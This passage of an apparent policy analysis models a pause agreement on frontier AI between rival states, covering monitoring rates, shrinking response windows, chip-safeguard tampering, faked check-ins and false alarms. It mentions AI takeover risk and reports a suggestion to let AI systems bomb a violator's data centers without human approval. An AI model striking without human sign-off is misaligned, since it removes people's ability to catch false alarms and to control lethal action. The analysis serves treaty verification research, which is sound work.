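| It advances and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 | 80% × (1 + 4) − 0.8 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 60% × (1 + 2) − 0.8 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 | 80% × 1 − 0.2 |

Without monitoring, each state does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

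### Two limits on monitoring

The response window, w, is the time in which a state can still act on a secret advance before it loses its position. Findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month. If we divide the window into n short intervals, the chance of a finding in each is about mw/n, and the chance of no finding in any of them is (1 − mw/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−mw). The chance of catching the violator in time is therefore

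1 − e^(−mw).

A violator gets 3.2 if it escapes and 1.0 if the other state catches it and restarts. Complying is at least as good if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which simplifies to

m ≥ 0.383 / w.

With a 12-month window, 0.032 findings per month are enough. At that rate, the first finding takes 31 months on average and has only a 32% chance of coming within the window. The simple inspection game gives the same probability, because the violator stands to gain 0.7 and lose 1.5, and 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5) is 32%.

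The cost of monitoring sets the other limit. Gan puts this cost at 27m for each state, so a state that joins the agreement gets 2.5 − 27m. It will join only if this is at least the 1.0 it would get from racing, so m can't exceed 0.056. The two limits meet when the window is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than the states gain by cooperating.

Inspectors can convert m into a target for each visit. If they come at random times, about once every three months, each visit must have about a 10% chance of revealing the secret program to achieve 0.032 findings per month.

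### Deterring a breakout and stopping one

A 32% chance of detection may deter a state, but if the state goes ahead anyway, it will succeed 68% of the time. To keep the chance of success below some level β, the monitoring rate has to be at least ln(1/β) / w. For a 12-month window:

| Breakouts found in time | Findings per month | Cost to each state | Chance that each quarterly visit must reveal the program |
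|---|---|---|---|
| 32% (enough to deter) | 0.032 | 0.86 | 10% |
| 49% (the most both will pay for) | 0.056 | 1.50 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.192 | 5.2 | 58% |
| 99% | 0.384 | 10.4 | impossible |

Shavit designed his sampling scheme for a 90% detection probability. In Gan's example, the states would accept that standard only if monitoring became 71% cheaper.

Settling for a 32% chance of catching a violator is risky because it relies on the violator judging that chance correctly. A government that believes the chance is only 20% expects a payoff of 2.76 from cheating and 2.5 from complying, so it will cheat and probably succeed. A state that could not survive a rival's breakout may therefore want much more monitoring than deterrence requires, even if that makes the agreement hard to accept.

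### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's main example, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, or learning from the leader's work. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so closing a six-month gap takes 12 months. This catch-up time is the response window if the leader can restart immediately.

When both states comply, the gap stays the same, but they keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the speed of research grows with its square root, so it doubles every year. If the follower starts cheating after two years, its own research is four times as fast as it would have been at the start. Diffusion doesn't speed up in the same way, so the catch-up time falls by about half:

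| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which cooperation is no longer worth its cost. Enough monitoring could still deter a violation at month 24, but each state's payoff would be 0.70, less than the 1.0 from racing.

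A treaty's fixed deadline for detecting violations can therefore become too long even if everyone complies. Detecting a violation within ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up.

*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from the research group Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion with much more extreme numbers. It calculates that under Plan A the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, a rapid advance to superintelligence that would have taken a year before this growth might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, so even detection within days could be too slow.

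Forethought suggests limiting the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, the window would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing. But *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that more computing power would let developers use safer, less efficient algorithms. Chips are also easier to keep away from secret projects than algorithms. Forethought acknowledges both advantages and is unsure which approach is safer. It would start by limiting chips because governments could add more later, but would find it much harder to get rid of data centers that companies had already built.

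### Cheaper monitoring and faster responses

Gan calculates the last month in which cooperation is worthwhile for different monitoring costs and delays in restarting:

| Monitoring cost | No delay | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As in the main example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | never | never | never |

A one-month delay, about as long as the 30-day snapback in the Iran deal, shortens the agreement by four months. Halving the monitoring cost extends it by almost 13 months. The calculation also cannot give a figure above 31.8 months, because the planned pause lasts 36 months and a violation that started after month 31.8 would not succeed before the scheduled restart.

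The states can also make cooperation more valuable by having the follower commit to as much safety research as the leader, in a way the leader can verify. This makes a catastrophe less likely while both comply. In one example, the chance falls from 10% to 6.8%, and the agreement remains worthwhile until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the monitoring cost by more than 27%.

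### Rivals that are nearly equal

A follower with as much computing power as the leader can close a six-month gap in 4.4 months through its own research. Deterring such a follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the states will pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

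If the states are equally capable, any secret advance puts one ahead, so Gan has to assume how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the progress that full-speed development would make in its first 12 months, cooperation is worthwhile until month 12.4. If six months' progress is enough, an agreement can't start.

China and the United States appear to be far from equal in computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, though one pair of sites doesn't show each country's total. An agreement could make the two countries more equal. According to Forethought, China would have 20% of the world's computing power in 2040 under Plan A, and the United States would have 35%. A follower with half the leader's computing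 power that relied entirely on its own research would catch up in 6.0 months, again too soon for an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

The dates also depend on how fast computing power grows and how much it speeds up research. Gan's six-month doubling time is shorter than recent estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. With a nine-month doubling time, the limit for equally capable rivals would move from month 12.4 to about month 17.

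However, Gan may underestimate how much computing power matters. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow a rapid AI takeoff by a factor of six, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. Gan's square-root rule gives a factor of only 3.2. With a factor of six and the original doubling time, the limit moves to about month 9. Changing both the factor and the doubling time puts the limit at about month 12, because the two changes nearly cancel.

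### Whether the other state would restart

A finding deters a violator only if the other state will respond to it. In Gan's example, restarting gives that state 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6, so the threat is credible. In general, a state will restart if what it expects to recover is worth more than the extra cost and danger:

chance of surviving a race × value of its share of control > extra development cost + added risk of catastrophe × value of survival.

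With the example's numbers, the left side is 60% × 2 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 20% × 1 = 0.8. If the chance of catastrophe in a race were above 53% and the other numbers were unchanged, the state would prefer to let its rival win.

Gan also replaces the example's risks with those of the broader simulation, which rests partly on figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. That post assumed a 75% chance of AI takeover in an unrestricted 18-month takeoff, "for the sake of example". In the simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both states race. At first, no amount of monitoring can deter a violation, because the victim would rather wait than restart. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is then worthwhile only until month 10.4.

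Assuming a much safer race doesn't solve the problem. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 28%, the threat to race is credible immediately, but the states gain so little by avoiding a race that they stop cooperating at month 0.1. Such an agreement works best when both governments think a race is dangerous enough to avoid, but not too dangerous to enter if the other side cheats.

Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the harsher response in Plan A, in which each side destroys the other's data centers after a violation. The victim would lose its own data centers too, and the violator might already have copied its models elsewhere. Gan's threat to restart development is easier to believe because the victim would sacrifice much less, but this response would leave the violator's chips intact.

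### How much depends on the chosen numbers

Gan stresses that the dates come from illustrative inputs and are not predictions of how long a treaty would last. The value of control is an especially uncertain input because there is no evidence of how highly a government would rate it. If both states value control at 8 instead of 4, the agreement lasts until about month 11 instead of month 18.9.

Gan also has to assume that even a temporary lead is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start of the pause overtakes the leader. But the leader is still the first to develop AI that outperforms top human experts, at month 39.6, if it restarts on schedule after 36 months. The breakout is worth 3.2 only if the follower can use its lead before then, for example to gain a military advantage.

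The general result is more reliable than the dates. A violator will need less and less time to catch up as long as computing power keeps growing and the violator can use it for research.

### What tampering would change

Gan treats monitoring as a single rate of findings and does not model the chips that might produce them. In practice, findings would come from several sources. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify such restrictions, some aimed at secret projects and others at declared chips or organizations. If the sources are independent, the total rate of findings is the sum of their individual rates.

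Suppose on-chip safeguards provide 0.03 findings per month, and whistleblowers and intelligence agencies provide another 0.01. With a 12-month window, the chance of catching a violator in time is 38%, which is enough to deter cheating. If the operator can silently disable the safeguards, only the 0.01 remains and the chance falls to 11%, while the verifier still believes its monitoring works. Cheating then has an average payoff of 2.95, compared with 2.5 for complying.

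Inspections can restore deterrence by making the tampering itself risky. In this example, cheating stops being worthwhile if inspectors have at least a 23% chance of discovering the tampering in time. If the operator has altered 1% of its chips and inspectors recognize one altered chip in ten, they need to sample about 260 chips at random for a 23% chance, compared with 3,000 for a 95% chance. The smaller sample is only enough to deter cheating, and it doesn't help against a software attack that leaves no trace.

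Tampering can also shorten the response window. In Gan's model, the secret program runs at full speed, but working safeguards might limit it to chips the verifier doesn't know about. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* cites a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could secretly divert about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power. It still puts the risk at 20% that a secret project would overtake the official ones or come close enough to force them to respond.

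Under Gan's formula, a rival with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months if it can secretly use all its research computing, about 11 months if it can use only 10%, and about 24 months if it can use only 1%. Safeguards that work on most chips would therefore give the leader more time even if they never detected a violation. A rival that could disable them on all its chips at once would both avoid detection and catch up faster.

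Reliable safeguards could also reduce the cost of monitoring. Gan assumes that doubling the rate of findings doubles the cost, which is reasonable for inspectors' visits but not for electronic check-ins. Aarne and Petrie argue that nearly real-time verification might leave a violator only hours to complete a decisive action. But this advantage depends on the check-ins being genuine, and a violator that can fake one can probably do so repeatedly.

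### What false alarms would change

In Gan's model, every finding of a violation is true and public. Real monitoring would also produce false alarms, since ordinary faults can make thousands of chips look suspicious. If a false alarm led the other state to restart AI development, two honest states would end up racing.

Suppose a false restart has a 10% chance of happening during the period the game covers. Cooperation is then worth 2.35 instead of 2.5 before monitoring costs. Each state has less to lose by cheating and will spend less on monitoring, so the shortest workable window rises from 6.9 to 9.8 months. The agreement lasts until about month 8 instead of month 18.9. With a 20% chance of a false restart, the states would not agree to pause.

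A cautious government that ignored doubtful findings would miss real violations. If it dismissed half of the true findings, the states would need twice as many true findings to deter a violation. This has the same effect as doubling the monitoring cost, which prevents an agreement from starting. Taking more time to check each finding would also shorten the agreement, by about four months for every month of delay.

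Forethought suggests that one way to avoid hesitation is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb a violator's data centers without human approval. This would make the response faster and the threat more credible, but it would also remove the last chance for a person to notice a false alarm.
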